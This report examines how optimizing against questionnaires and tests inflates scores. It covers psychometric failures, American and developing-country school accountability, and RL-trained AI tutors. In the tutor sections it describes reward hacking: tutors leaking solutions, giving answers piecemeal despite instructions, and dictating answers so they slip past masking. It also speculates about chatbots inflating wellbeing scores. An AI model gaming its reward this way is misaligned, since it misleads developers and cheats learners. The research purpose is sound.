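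*Discriminant validity* is how well a score stays distinct from measures of other constructs. Checking it may reveal a general response push that factor analysis of one scale can't detect. Suppose a second five-item scale measures the quality of a person's relationships, and that relationship quality itself correlates 0.5 with life satisfaction. Without a push, the two scores correlate 0.42. If the same push affects both scales, they correlate 0.72. A developer using the PERMA Profiler could check whether its five scores become more strongly correlated among a chatbot's users. This would not prove a push, since a real improvement in one part of someone's life can also spread to others.

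### Measurement invariance between treated and untreated people

Mitchell and colleagues propose treating a chatbot as an intervention and measuring its effects on people. That means comparing users with non-users, or the same users before and after they use it. The comparison depends on measurement invariance, which researchers test in three increasingly strict steps. *Configural* invariance requires the same items to belong to the same factors in both groups. *Metric* invariance also requires equal loadings (λᵢ), and *scalar* invariance adds equal intercepts (τᵢ).

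A shifted intercept is enough to make a comparison of averages misleading. For example, a chatbot's users and non-users might be equally satisfied and both average 5 on each item of a five-item scale. If the chatbot then teaches its users to agree with one of the statements, raising their answers to it by 1 point, users will average 5.2 and non-users 5.0. The loadings and the correlations among items are the same in both groups, so analyzing either group separately would not reveal the problem.

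Treatment for insomnia may have lowered scores on one item of an insomnia scale by more than the overall improvement explains. Verdam, van Ballegooijen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-evaluating randomized clinical trials of psychological interventions*, combined two trials of online cognitive behavioural therapy, with 163 people in the analysis. They fitted a one-factor model to a seven-item insomnia scale before and after treatment, then forced the loadings and intercepts to stay equal over time. This made the fit significantly worse, and they traced the problem to the intercept of "Difficulty staying asleep", which had fallen in the treated group but not significantly in the control group. At the same overall level of insomnia, treated patients reported 0.75 standard deviations less difficulty on this item after treatment than before. Allowing for the shift reduced the treated group's overall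 improvement from 1.92 to 1.75 standard deviations.

The researchers suggest that patients had changed how they used the answer scale. But staying asleep may instead have improved more than the other symptoms, because the therapy restricted patients' time in bed so that they would spend more of it asleep. In the model, any change peculiar to one item counts as a change in how people answer it. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require outside evidence, such as a sleep recording.

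Psychometricians call the general problem *differential item functioning*. It occurs when people in two groups have the same level of the construct but different expected answers to an item. Treatment can produce a lot of it. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (2024) found that SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant, reduced depression on average in trials, but that the standard deviation of the effects on single items was nearly as large as the average effect. If item effects followed a normal distribution with that spread, up to about one item in six would show no benefit. The measured benefit would then depend on which items a scale included. In the paper's simulations, ignoring this variation made standard errors as much as 50% too small, so results looked much more certain than they were.

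Sometimes the less strict forms of invariance fail too. *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* followed adolescents in hospital. The number of factors in the clinicians' rating scale changed over the first assessments. The patients' own questionnaire kept the same factors, but the loadings changed. *Factor structure and measurement invariance across various demographic groups and over time*, a study of Spanish primary care patients, is more encouraging. Their PHQ-9 scores improved by 0.78 standard deviations over three months of treatment, and the questionnaire's structure held. The researchers conclude that the improvement reflects a true change in depression.

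That conclusion is probably right for those patients, but passing an invariance test would not justify it for a chatbot trained on the PHQ-9. Influence that raises each answer in proportion to the item's loading produces exactly the same data as a real improvement, so no test of loadings and intercepts can separate the two, however many people answer. Coaching that affects most of the items can also make the unaffected ones look faulty. If it raises four answers out of five equally, the simplest description of the data is that satisfaction has risen and the fifth item's intercept has fallen, so a researcher might drop the only item that still worked.

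### Response shift

Treatment can also cause a *response shift*, a change in a person's internal standards, priorities or understanding of a question that alters their answers without a matching change in the construct. Researchers distinguish three kinds. In *recalibration*, the answer options come to mean something else to the person. For example, a patient who has learned more about depression may no longer choose "occasionally" for the same amount of sadness. In *reprioritization*, some parts of the construct become more important to the person. In *reconceptualization*, the person understands the construct differently, for example by starting to count bad sleep as part of depression.

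The *then-test* can test for recalibration. After treatment, people rate their current state and then re-rate, by today's standards, how they were at the start. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of patients six months after brain tumour surgery, defines recalibration as the new rating of the starting point minus the original one, and adjusted change as the current rating minus the new rating of the starting point. Suppose a woman scored 20 on the SWLS before using a companion chatbot and scores 26 now, but now thinks she should have said 17 at the start. Her recalibration is −3 points, and her adjusted change is 9 points instead of the 6-point difference between her original and current scores.

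The then-test relies on people's memory and their beliefs about whether something has helped them. If the chatbot has merely convinced this woman that it is good for her, she may rate her past as worse than it was, and the adjustment will exaggerate the benefit. But if a passing good mood raises both of her new ratings equally, it won't affect the adjusted change.

Structural equation methods, such as the one used by Verdam and colleagues, need no extra questions. They fit a model of the items to answers from both occasions and test which parameters changed. A changed intercept counts as recalibration, a changed loading as reprioritization, and a loading that drops to zero as reconceptualization. These methods can't detect a change in standards that affects all the answers in proportion to their loadings. They can also lack statistical power. In the three datasets that Verdam and colleagues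 analysed, the overall test had a 37% to 55% chance of detecting medium-sized shifts, although testing parameters one by one had more power.

The rate at which studies detect response shift depends heavily on the method. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) combined 5,597 tests for it from 171 studies of patients. On average, about one test in five was positive. The rate was 30% for the then-test, 14% for methods based on models of the items, and 50% for regression methods. An earlier review (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) found at least one response shift in 87% of studies, which is compatible with most tests being negative because most studies test for many shifts.

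The average shift in the 2024 review was 0.30 standard deviations, enough to create or hide a typical treatment effect. But the reviewers ignored the direction of each shift when averaging, so the figure doesn't show whether shifts usually make treatments look better than they are. Ignoring direction also means that random errors raise the average instead of cancelling out. The figure comes mostly from the then-test, because only about 3% of the effects tested with structural equation methods had a usable size.

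Where researchers have compared results with and without the adjustment, the difference has often been small. Verdam and colleagues also studied people with diabetes who received online therapy for depression. One part of the depression scale showed a shift of 0.96 standard deviations in the treated group, but the adjustment raised the group's overall improvement only from 1.51 to 1.58. Carlier, van Eeden and colleagues (2019) tested 206 psychiatric outpatients in *Testing for response shift in treatment evaluation of change in self‐reported psychopathology*. They found several shifts, but none affected their assessment of the treatment, according to Verdam and colleagues.

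Still, none of these treatments aimed to produce good questionnaire answers. A closer parallel may be a four-week health programme for people with high blood pressure, described in *Detecting response shift in health-related quality of life measurement*. Participants rated their social functioning better afterwards than their declining mental health would have predicted. The researchers think that health education and comparison with other patients may have changed the participants' standards. A chatbot could do the same through conversation, and training would reinforce whatever raised the score. This might take a while. *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a 2026 study of knee surgery patients followed for up to two years, describes such shifts as more likely when questionnaires are far apart, and Sawatzky and colleagues found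 that shifts were largest on average, at 0.45, over periods of more than a year. Response shift probably matters little for a satisfaction survey at the end of a chat, but it might matter for a companion that people use for years.

Whether a response shift is an error depends on the construct. Verdam and colleagues note that the shift can itself be a benefit, since therapists often set out to change how patients judge events. The SWLS asks whether a person's life is close to their ideal, so a lonely man who stops wanting friends can score higher without gaining a friend. His higher score is accurate as a measure of how he judges his life, but it may badly mislead a developer who wanted to know whether he was living well.

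### What repeated asking does to answers

The anxiety experiment by Anvari and colleagues is an example of *initial elevation*, in which people report more negative feelings the first time they answer a scale than they do later. For decades researchers couldn't tell whether the later drop was a real improvement, since time also passes between surveys. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues separated the effect of answering for the first time from the effect of time passing by randomly assigning people to start on different days. In their first study, law graduates and their partners kept a diary around the date of a bar exam. One group started a week after the exam, and its graduates initially reported 0.84 standard deviations more morning anxiety than those who had kept the diary all along, even though the exam was over for everyone.

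Later experiments found smaller effects. Anvari and colleagues tested the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question on suicidal thoughts, with a two-week gap. First-time respondents averaged 9.17 points and repeat respondents 8.47, a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. In another of their experiments, the anxiety questions were new to both groups, and the difference disappeared. This suggests that scores fall because people have answered the same questions before, rather than because taking part in a study calms them down.

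Diary studies have produced weaker evidence of initial elevation. *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect* (Cerino, Schneider and colleagues, 2022) analysed seven studies that asked people about their feelings repeatedly in daily life, and found little evidence of a consistent effect. *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* found no effect. Experiments that randomize starting dates are better evidence that the effect exists, because daily life can mask it in diaries. But its size clearly varies a lot, and it is smaller for positive feelings.

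For symptom scales, initial elevation makes a useless product look mildly helpful. A mental health app that gave its users the PHQ-8 at sign-up and again two weeks later could expect an improvement of about 0.7 points from this effect alone. Shrout and colleagues calculated that initial elevation would have nearly tripled the apparent effect of an exam on students' physical symptoms. *Not just spontaneous remission* (2026) lists other reasons symptom scores fall after sign-up, including patients who exaggerate at screening to get help, and regression to the mean, which occurs because people tend to seek help when they feel unusually bad. The remedy is a control group that answers on the same schedule. Without one, a system rewarded for falling symptom scores would earn some reward just by giving the questionnaire twice.

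First answers can also be unusually high or low. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* (Blozis, 2024) shows that this can distort estimates of how much people vary. Alpha and standardized effect sizes both depend on that variation, so they can be distorted too.

People also pay less attention when a survey is repeated many times. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures*, review studies that questioned people several times a day. In one, response times fell by 32% within a week. In another, the share of extremely fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 surveys. Some careless respondents give the same answer to every question. Like people who agree with every statement, they look perfectly consistent on the SWLS and can raise alpha. Stone and colleagues also cite evidence that people become stricter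 about what counts as anxiety after answering questions about it, so the meaning of a question may shift slightly even for attentive respondents.

A pupil who takes the same form of a learning test twice may remember the items, so the second score can rise without any teaching.

### Ceilings, norms and clinical cut-offs

A scale loses sensitivity as people approach its maximum. If 60% of a chatbot's users already score 35 out of 35 on the SWLS, an improvement that would otherwise add one point to every user's score can raise the average by only 0.4 points. Harm can also go unnoticed, because users who would score above 35 if the scale allowed it can become less satisfied for some time before their answers change. Symptom scales have the same problem at zero, as do seller ratings in online marketplaces where almost every seller has close to five stars.

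The average gives little warning that many users are reaching the top of the scale, since a high average is what the developer wanted. Standardized effect sizes can even look better. Suppose that scores would follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 if the SWLS had no maximum. At an average of 25, the maximum hardly matters and the actual standard deviation is 4.9. If optimization moves the underlying average to 33, about a third of users reach the maximum and the standard deviation falls to 3.6. A one-point difference between two versions of the chatbot then counts as 0.28 standard deviations instead of 0.20, although the difference itself is no larger. The share of users at the maximum is more useful and easy to report.

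*Norms* show how a score compares with those of a reference population. If optimization raises every user's answers without changing the construct, a typical user moves up the percentiles. If the company then calculated new norms from its own users, the typical user would return to the 50th percentile and the inflation would be harder to find. The same thing can happen without any decision by the company if so many people use chatbots that the reference population's answers are inflated too.

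Clinical cut-offs are the most worrying case because people act on them. At a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 correctly classifies 85% of depressed people and 85% of everyone else. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, and a chatbot lowers everybody's total by 2 points without making anyone less depressed, the cut-off will identify only 74% of depressed users. If one user in ten is depressed, the share of users above the cut-off will fall from 22% to about 14%, which the company could easily present as a drop of more than a third in depression. Alpha and the correlation between PHQ-9 scores and clinical interviews would not change. Only interviews with users who score below the cut-off would reveal the depressed people it now misses.

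### Failures, warning signs and evidence

In the table, "derived" means the failure follows from the models and invented numbers above, and "observed" means researchers have found it in people's answers or test scores.

| Property | Likely failure | Warning sign | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliability | Alpha rises or holds steady while validity falls | Often none; sometimes a jump in the correlations between items | Rise derived; a steady alpha during a shift in answers observed by Anvari and colleagues |
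| Criterion and predictive validity | The score predicts outcomes less well, or its gains stop matching real gains | Changes in the score no longer go with changes in a separate outcome | Derived for surveys; false gains observed in school tests |
| Factor structure | Uneven coaching creates an extra factor, but a general push does not | Some items correlate more with each other than with the rest | Derived; changes in structure observed during depression treatment, with unclear causes |
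| Discriminant validity | Scores for different constructs become more alike | Rising correlations between separate scales | Derived |
| Measurement invariance | Equally well people answer differently after using the system | Shifted loadings or intercepts | Observed in treatment studies, with mixed results; the failure to detect an even push is derived |
| Stable internal standards | Response shift changes answers more than the construct | People rate their starting point differently in hindsight | Observed in about one test in five; often little effect on a trial's result |
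| Stability under repeated asking | Symptom reports fall after the first survey, and careless answers increase | New respondents report more symptoms than repeat respondents on the same day | Observed in randomized experiments; mixed results in diary studies |
| Sensitivity near the maximum | The score misses further improvement and some harm | Many users at the maximum; a shrinking standard deviation | Derived |
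| Norms and cut-offs | Percentiles and cut-offs lose their meaning | Fewer users cross a cut-off, but interviews find as many cases | Derived |

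## What happened when schools were judged by test scores

Schools have the longest record of people under pressure to raise other people's scores on a measure. During the 1980s many American states and districts began using achievement tests to hold teachers and schools to account. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 then required every state to test pupils each year from third to eighth grade and to judge schools by the results. To find out whether pupils have learned more, researchers usually look at a second test of the same subject that carries no rewards or penalties. If pupils know more mathematics, they should do better on both tests.

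### A district that changed its test

Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied third graders in a large, poor urban district that had replaced one commercial multiple-choice test with another after spring 1986. The district reported scores as grade equivalents, in years and months of schooling, and the national median for a third grader in spring was 3.7. In the median school, mathematics scores fell from 4.25 on the old test to 3.7 in the new test's first year. By 1990, scores on the new test had risen to about 4.3.

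The researchers then gave the old test again to 840 pupils in 36 schools. The median school scored 3.83, about four months of schooling below the 1986 result on the same test. After adjusting for the old test's easier norms, they estimated that the 1990 gap between the two tests was about six months.

Low effort on a test that didn't count probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A few weeks after the official test, the researchers gave another group of pupils a parallel form of it, with new questions in the same style. This test had no consequences either, yet scores came within a month of the official ones. Recent practice may have made up for some loss of effort, but probably not six months' worth. The close match also suggests that pupils had not just memorized the official questions, since what they had learned worked on new questions of the same kind.

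A third group of pupils took a test that covered the same content as the official one but included open-ended questions and questions with more than one right answer. After the researchers used pupils in two other districts to adjust for the harder format, the group still scored 15 percentile points, or seven months, lower in mathematics than on the official test. In reading they scored three months lower, and the median school did about as well on the old reading test as on the new one.

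In *Source of Lake Wobegon*, Phelps criticizes the study for naming neither the district nor the tests. The researchers had promised confidentiality because taking part was politically risky, and one of their main sites still withdrew weeks before testing. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the later studies, which name both the places and the tests.

### State tests and the national assessment

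Most of those studies compare a state's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that has no consequences and is given only to samples of pupils. Each pupil answers only some of the questions, so NAEP can cover much more of a subject than a state test.

Kentucky's state test showed large gains in the 1990s. Koretz and Barron examined whether those gains were real in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (2016), cite that study among those that found gains on state tests two to six times as large as those on NAEP. Kentucky's teachers attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills, according to *Perceived Effects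 of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996).

The gap was larger in New York. Over the first three years of the state's testing programme, eighth-grade mathematics scores on its own test rose nearly seven times as much as its NAEP scores did over the four years spanning that period. The state's education commissioner publicly called the results misleading.

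Pupils' reading can improve even when their state test scores are inflated. Kentucky's fourth graders did better on NAEP reading in 1998 than in 1994. Excluding more pupils with disabilities from the later test could have produced this gain. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state's reading test, and concluded that the gain was as large as first reported. This doesn't show that the state's testing programme caused the gain.

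In Texas, pupils had to pass the state test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the results affected evaluations of teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared fourth graders' reading scores in 1994 and 1998. White pupils gained 0.31 standard deviations on the TAAS and 0.13 on NAEP, a national test. Black and Hispanic pupils gained more on the TAAS, up to 0.49, but only 0.15 on NAEP. The results in fourth-grade mathematics were more encouraging. NAEP scores rose by 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations over four years, well above the national gain, though TAAS scores rose much more.

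The two tests also showed opposite trends in racial inequality. On NAEP, the gap between white and black fourth graders in reading was a full standard deviation in 1998, slightly wider than four years earlier. On the TAAS, it was about half as large and shrinking. A ceiling effect among the highest scorers may explain some of this difference, but Klein and colleagues also cite evidence that teachers in low-scoring schools spent more time on test preparation.

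Klein and colleagues gave three tests other than the TAAS to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. Among individual pupils, TAAS mathematics scores correlated .46 with scores on an open-ended mathematics test. Among school averages, the correlation was only .02, although averages on the three other tests correlated .71 to .88 with one another. The TAAS could therefore distinguish strong pupils from weak ones but not identify the schools whose pupils did well on other tests.

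However, the sample had only twenty schools and was not random. Even in a random sample of that size, a correlation of .02 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −.4 to .5. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to generalize from these schools. The sample also lacked the expected link between poverty and low TAAS scores, but Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* reports that the link appears when all Texas schools are included.

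### Chicago's gains, question by question

In 1996–97 Chicago began requiring third, sixth and eighth graders to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Those who failed went to summer school, and those who failed again repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met national norms in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs.

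In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) used pupils' backgrounds, earlier scores and the existing trend to predict what Chicago's pupils would have scored without the city's accountability policy. By 2000 they were 0.3 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.2 in reading, while scores in comparable Midwestern cities had stayed roughly flat. Chicago pupils' scores on a state test that no longer mattered much were already rising before the policy and did not rise any faster afterwards. The journal version (Jacob 2005) limits the state-test finding to younger pupils.

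Chicago reused forms of its test, though never in consecutive years, so Jacob could compare how different year groups answered identical questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on basic skills such as computation, and by 1.7 on estimation, data interpretation and word problems. In reading, gains varied little by question type but were larger towards the end of the test, at 3.6 points on the first fifth and 6.7 on the last fifth. Jacob attributes this to more pupils concentrating until the end, which takes effort but no extra knowledge.

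### How schools raised the scores

The coaching in these schools rarely required dishonesty. Memorizing the common Pythagorean ratios helps, for example, because test writers avoid triangles that would make pupils work out square roots by hand. Koretz and Béguin describe a test writer who, out of habit, always draws straight-line graphs with positive slopes that cross the vertical axis above zero. A teacher who noticed this could skip negative slopes altogether. Teachers can also tell pupils to answer multiple-choice questions by elimination, which may let them find the right answer without solving the problem.

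Schools shifted effort between subjects as well as within them. Chicago's gains in mathematics and reading were two to four times as large as those in science and social studies, which didn't count towards promotion or probation. Schools also shifted effort between pupils. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues review studies of "bubble students", whose expected scores fall just below the pass mark. Teachers gave these pupils extra attention, and the pupils made more progress than others on the tests that counted, but not on low-stakes tests.

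A school can also raise its average by changing who takes the test. In Chicago, the share of pupils in special education rose from 11.6% to 13.9%, and many of their scores didn't count. Schools also made more pupils repeat the grades before those with a required score. Cheating by teachers and pupils also increased substantially, but Jacob cites an estimate that it explains an extremely small part of the city's gains.

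### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

States and cities don't adopt testing policies at random, so it is hard to be sure what would have happened without them. Two trials of teacher bonuses avoided this problem by choosing the schools by lottery.

In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer randomly assigned 50 of 100 rural schools to a programme that rewarded teachers for their pupils' exam scores (*Teacher Incentives in Developing Countries*, 2008). The programme ran for two years from 1998 and penalized schools when pupils missed the exams. Their *Teacher Incentives* reports that scores rose on the exams linked to the rewards but not on unrelated exams. More pupils sat the exams, but the number dropping out of school did not fall.

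Teachers did not come to school more often or set more homework, but they did hold more preparation sessions outside normal hours. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Teacher Incentives Based on Students' Test Scores in Kenya* reports an increase of 4.2 percentage points in the first year and 7.4 in the second. The test score gains disappeared after the programme ended, according to NBER's *Teacher Incentives*.

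*Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan and Sundararaman, 2011) reports an experiment in India that paid teachers bonuses for their pupils' gains in mathematics and language. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were 0.28 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and 0.16 in language, according to working-paper results quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Teacher Performance Pay* (2009). They did better on questions that tested understanding as well as rote learning, and in subjects that earned no bonus.

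The results most likely differed because the teachers did different things. In India, too, better attendance was not the main reason scores rose, but J-PAL reports that teachers who were present taught harder and more effectively. More teaching may have been the easiest way to raise scores there, just as a few lessons are the easiest way to raise the algebra score of a pupil who knows no algebra. The Indian test may also have helped, because teachers had to prepare pupils for questions that tested understanding. But neither trial varied these conditions, so this explanation is a guess.

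To check the gains, researchers in Kenya used separate exams, while those in India used questions about understanding from the same test as the rote questions, which is a weaker check on score inflation. The gains in unrewarded subjects are good evidence that teachers didn't neglect those subjects, but they don't show how pupils would have done on an unfamiliar mathematics test.

### What a second test can't settle

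Suppose a state's curriculum covers half of what NAEP tests, and better teaching raises performance on that half by 0.4 standard deviations. The state test will show a gain of 0.4 and NAEP a gain of about 0.2, even if teachers haven't coached students for the test or neglected the other half. The larger figure is inflated only if people take it to describe mathematics in general rather than the state's curriculum.

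This seems to explain part of the Texas results. Jacob (2007), in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, found that differences in skills and format between the two tests could explain the faster rise in TAAS scores among fourth graders, but not among eighth graders.

Pupils' motivation can also make scores on two tests differ. Koretz and Béguin think this matters less for trends than for comparisons in a single year, because pupils who don't try on a low-stakes test probably didn't try on it the year before either. But Chicago's policy may have changed how hard pupils tried. Jacob points out in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that if pupils tried harder on the city's test and less hard on the state's, the city's scores would have risen faster even if the tests had been identical. Using a second test as a check also has practical problems. NAEP covers only three grades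 and isn't given every year, and different pupils may miss each test. Koretz and Béguin would therefore rather put the checking questions inside the main test.

Jacob also defends narrow gains, because a pupil who has learned to add fractions has learned something, even if they are no better at word problems. Chicago's scores on the state test continued to rise, so pupils may not have lost much in other skills as a result.

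These objections make the size of the inflation uncertain, but they give much less reason to doubt that it occurred. State gains two to six times as large as national ones probably overstate the inflation where the tests cover different material. However, low effort can't easily explain the gap in the district that changed its test, and differences in content and format don't explain the eighth-grade results in Texas. In Kenya, the lottery rules out most other explanations for the gains on rewarded exams, although low effort or different content could still have hidden gains on the unrelated exams.

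### From teachers to AI systems

Findings that depend on the tests and the pupils should also apply to AI tutors. A tutor trained to raise test scores will probably favour skills that the test covers heavily and that pupils learn quickly, as happened with computation in Chicago. Who takes the test could also change, as it did in schools, and the average gain may rise if struggling pupils give up on the tutor before the post-test. Developers could copy the Kenyan programme and count a missing test against the tutor.

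AI developers may be able to raise test scores much faster than schools did. Chicago's gains grew over four years, partly because later pupils had spent longer under the policy. A developer can try thousands of variations of an AI tutor in a day if a model predicts the scores, but each trial still takes weeks if real children have to learn something and take a test. Software can also search for shortcuts more easily. Teachers rely on old questions and preparation books, whereas an automated search could exploit a pattern that neither the test's writers nor the tutor's developers had noticed.

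Teachers also find different shortcuts, and some don't look for any. A popular AI tutor would use the same shortcut with all its pupils, so their scores might all inflate by similar amounts. Correlations between scores would not reveal this. Researchers would have fewer unaffected pupils for comparison, and both Jacob and the Kenyan team relied on such pupils.

The largest difference between teachers and AI tutors may be fear of being caught. A teacher who changes answer sheets can lose a career, and many teachers would refuse anyway because they want their pupils to learn. Training that rewards only the score includes neither restraint, so the small share of Chicago's gains that came from cheating doesn't show that AI tutors would cheat as little. An AI tutor that gives away test answers will earn the same reward as one that teaches, unless its developers penalize it. But cheating by an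 AI tutor may be easier to detect. Neal (2011), in *The Design of Performance Pay in Education*, notes that supervisors can't see most of what teachers do, whereas an AI company can record every exchange with a pupil and search the records for leaked answers.

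## Learning tests as rewards for AI tutors

To reward an AI tutor for what its pupils learn, a developer needs a test result for every lesson, and training takes thousands of lessons. Real pupils can't supply results quickly enough, so researchers use a second language model as the pupil. Nearly all the evidence on such training therefore comes from simulations. Trials with human learners have mostly tested chatbots that were not trained on test scores.

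### Training against a simulated student

The usual method is reinforcement learning. For a tutor, one round has five steps:

1. **Pre-test.** The student model attempts a problem several times without help. The share of correct answers is its starting level.
2. **Dialogue.** The tutor and the student exchange messages about a problem until the tutor ends the conversation or they reach a limit.
3. **Post-test.** The student makes several more attempts at a problem, with some or all of the dialogue in front of it.
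4. **Gain.** A program works out the improvement, subtracts any penalties and records the result as the reward.
5. **Update.** The tutor has several separate dialogues about the same problem. Training makes the tutor's messages more likely if their dialogue scored above the group's average, and less likely if it scored below.

The student model is *frozen*, meaning that training never changes it. It retains nothing from one dialogue to the next, and it can "learn" only from the text in its context during the post-test. The choice of that text and of the post-test problem therefore determines which kinds of tutoring earn a high reward.

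### Retesting the same problem

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small open model in this way. Their tutor is now known as TutorRL. The student was another small model, and the lessons covered 10,000 mathematics problems that the student could solve between 1% and 60% of the time. After each dialogue the student tried the same problem again with the whole conversation still visible. AI judges also read the conversation and rejected it if the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful. The reward was

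reward = share of correct final answers − λ × (1 if any judge rejects the dialogue, otherwise 0)

where λ is the size of the penalty. The formula leaves out the pre-test, but this makes no difference to training, because the dialogues in a group all start from the same level.

Suppose a student solves a problem 30% of the time, and a good series of hints would raise this to 60%. To give those hints, the tutor has to find the student's mistake, and the student has to follow the hints. Stating the answer raises the success rate to nearly 100% in one message, because the student only has to copy it. Without a penalty, telling gets a reward of about 1.0 and teaching gets 0.6. Teaching gets the higher reward only if the penalty λ is above 0.4, or above 0.8 if the judges catch just half the cases of telling. On a harder problem, where hints would get the student only to 20%, λ would have to be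 above 0.8 even with reliable judges. No single penalty is right for every problem, and a very large one trains the tutor to hold back help that the student needs.

Before training, the tutor gave away the solution in 29.3% of test dialogues and raised the student's success rate by 11.3 percentage points. Training without a penalty increased the improvement to 36.2 points, but also increased the leaks to 89.5%. With the penalty λ set to 1.5, the improvement was 21.2 points and the leaks fell to 5.4%. Tutors trained with low penalties also gave the answer away in pieces, with questions such as "2+3=?", despite instructions not to. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real test of learning would come later and use different problems, and that they had not tried the tutor with real students.

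### A new problem, with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, Macina, Kapur and Sachan of ETH Zurich, two of whom had worked on TutorRL, proposed changing the test instead of adjusting the penalty. *The Assistance Dilemma* describes their training method, Eduardo, which makes two changes to the post-test.

First, the student is tested on a variant of the problem that it has not seen. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same solution method, then solved its own variant from scratch. The researchers kept a variant only if the two answers matched, which left 8,671 pairs. Second, the program replaces everything the tutor said with "(hidden)", so the student takes the test with only its own side of the conversation.

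The variants can be very close to the originals. In one pair, the tutored problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085 and the test problem asks the same about 34,034. The answers differ, but the numbers share four of their five prime factors. A student that copied the factors into its own messages would already have most of those it needed for the test, even if it didn't understand the method.

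The researchers also added two pass-or-fail checks, or *gates*. An AI judge reads the dialogue and decides whether everything the tutor said was correct and whether the tutor gave away the solution. A tutor fails the second gate if it names the key method before the student has attempted anything, even in a question.

The reward starts from the student's gain g. If the student does better on the post-test than on the pre-test, g is the normalized gain, the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved. Otherwise g is simply the post-test result minus the pre-test result. The reward is then

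- g × e, if the dialogue passes both gates and g is positive
- g, if it passes both gates and g is zero or negative
- −0.2, if it fails either gate

The factor e discourages long-winded tutoring. It equals 1 while the tutor's visible text and private reasoning both stay within a set length per message, and it shrinks as either goes over.

For example, if a student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and 10 of 16 afterwards, its success rate rises from 0.25 to 0.625, so g is 0.375/0.75, or 0.5. A concise tutor then gets a reward of 0.5, and one whose visible messages are all twice the allowed length gets 0.25. A tutor that gave away the solution gets −0.2, however well the student did. A typical training run has about 25,600 dialogues and takes 10 to 12 hours.

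### Equal gains from teaching and telling

To find out what each part contributed, Macina and colleagues trained versions of their smallest tutor, each with one part missing. They tested all the versions on 494 new problems and used a separate scoring model to compare each tutor's replies with what human teachers had written at the same point in real lessons.

| Training | Simulated gain | Dialogues with the solution handed over | Replies scored above the human teacher's |
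| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the unseen variant | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |

The gains are practically the same. Each has a margin of error of about 0.04, so a developer who watched only the gain could not tell a tutor that gives away the solution in three dialogues out of ten from one that does so in six. (The 13% in the last row isn't reliable. More than a quarter of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, because its private reasoning had used up the space, and an empty message can't leak anything.)

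Hiding the tutor's words removed the advantage of telling the student the solution but did not penalize it. The frozen student gained about 0.24 whether it worked out the solution or copied it, so training did not push the tutor to stop telling. Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts during the dialogue. Even tutors that gave away the solution in 83% to 93% of dialogues produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14.

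The gates also worked less well than one might infer from the 31%. The largest Eduardo model gave away the solution in 9% of dialogues both before and after training. Among the models with usable figures from before training, only one improved greatly, from 98% to 32%.

Leak rates depend heavily on the judge. The untrained model behind TutorRL leaked in 29% of dialogues in the 2025 study and 93% in the 2026 study, where TutorRL itself leaked in 83%. The 2026 study used a different judge and different instructions for the tutor, so their figures can't be compared directly. A developer who reports a low leak rate should also report what counted as a leak.

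Training also changed how the tutors taught. In a separate set of simulated lessons, the largest model's requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0% of its moves to 21.8%, and its guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%. The reward includes neither behavior, so these increases are encouraging. But the model's requests for the student to work independently fell to 0% of its moves. Good tutors withdraw their help as a pupil improves, though the benefit appears over several problems, and each training dialogue ended after one. Without any teacher deciding to do it, the model made the same kind of shift that schools made when they taught less of what the test left out.

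During development, the researchers also saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it. The answer then appeared in what the student said, and the masking did not remove it. The researchers now reject dialogues in which the tutor dictates what the student should say.

The comparison in the table used one model size and only one training run for each version, so another run might give somewhat different leak rates. The student was always the same frozen model, which doesn't get bored or discouraged and makes different mistakes than a child would. It also has no lasting memory, so the results can't show whether learning lasts until the following week.

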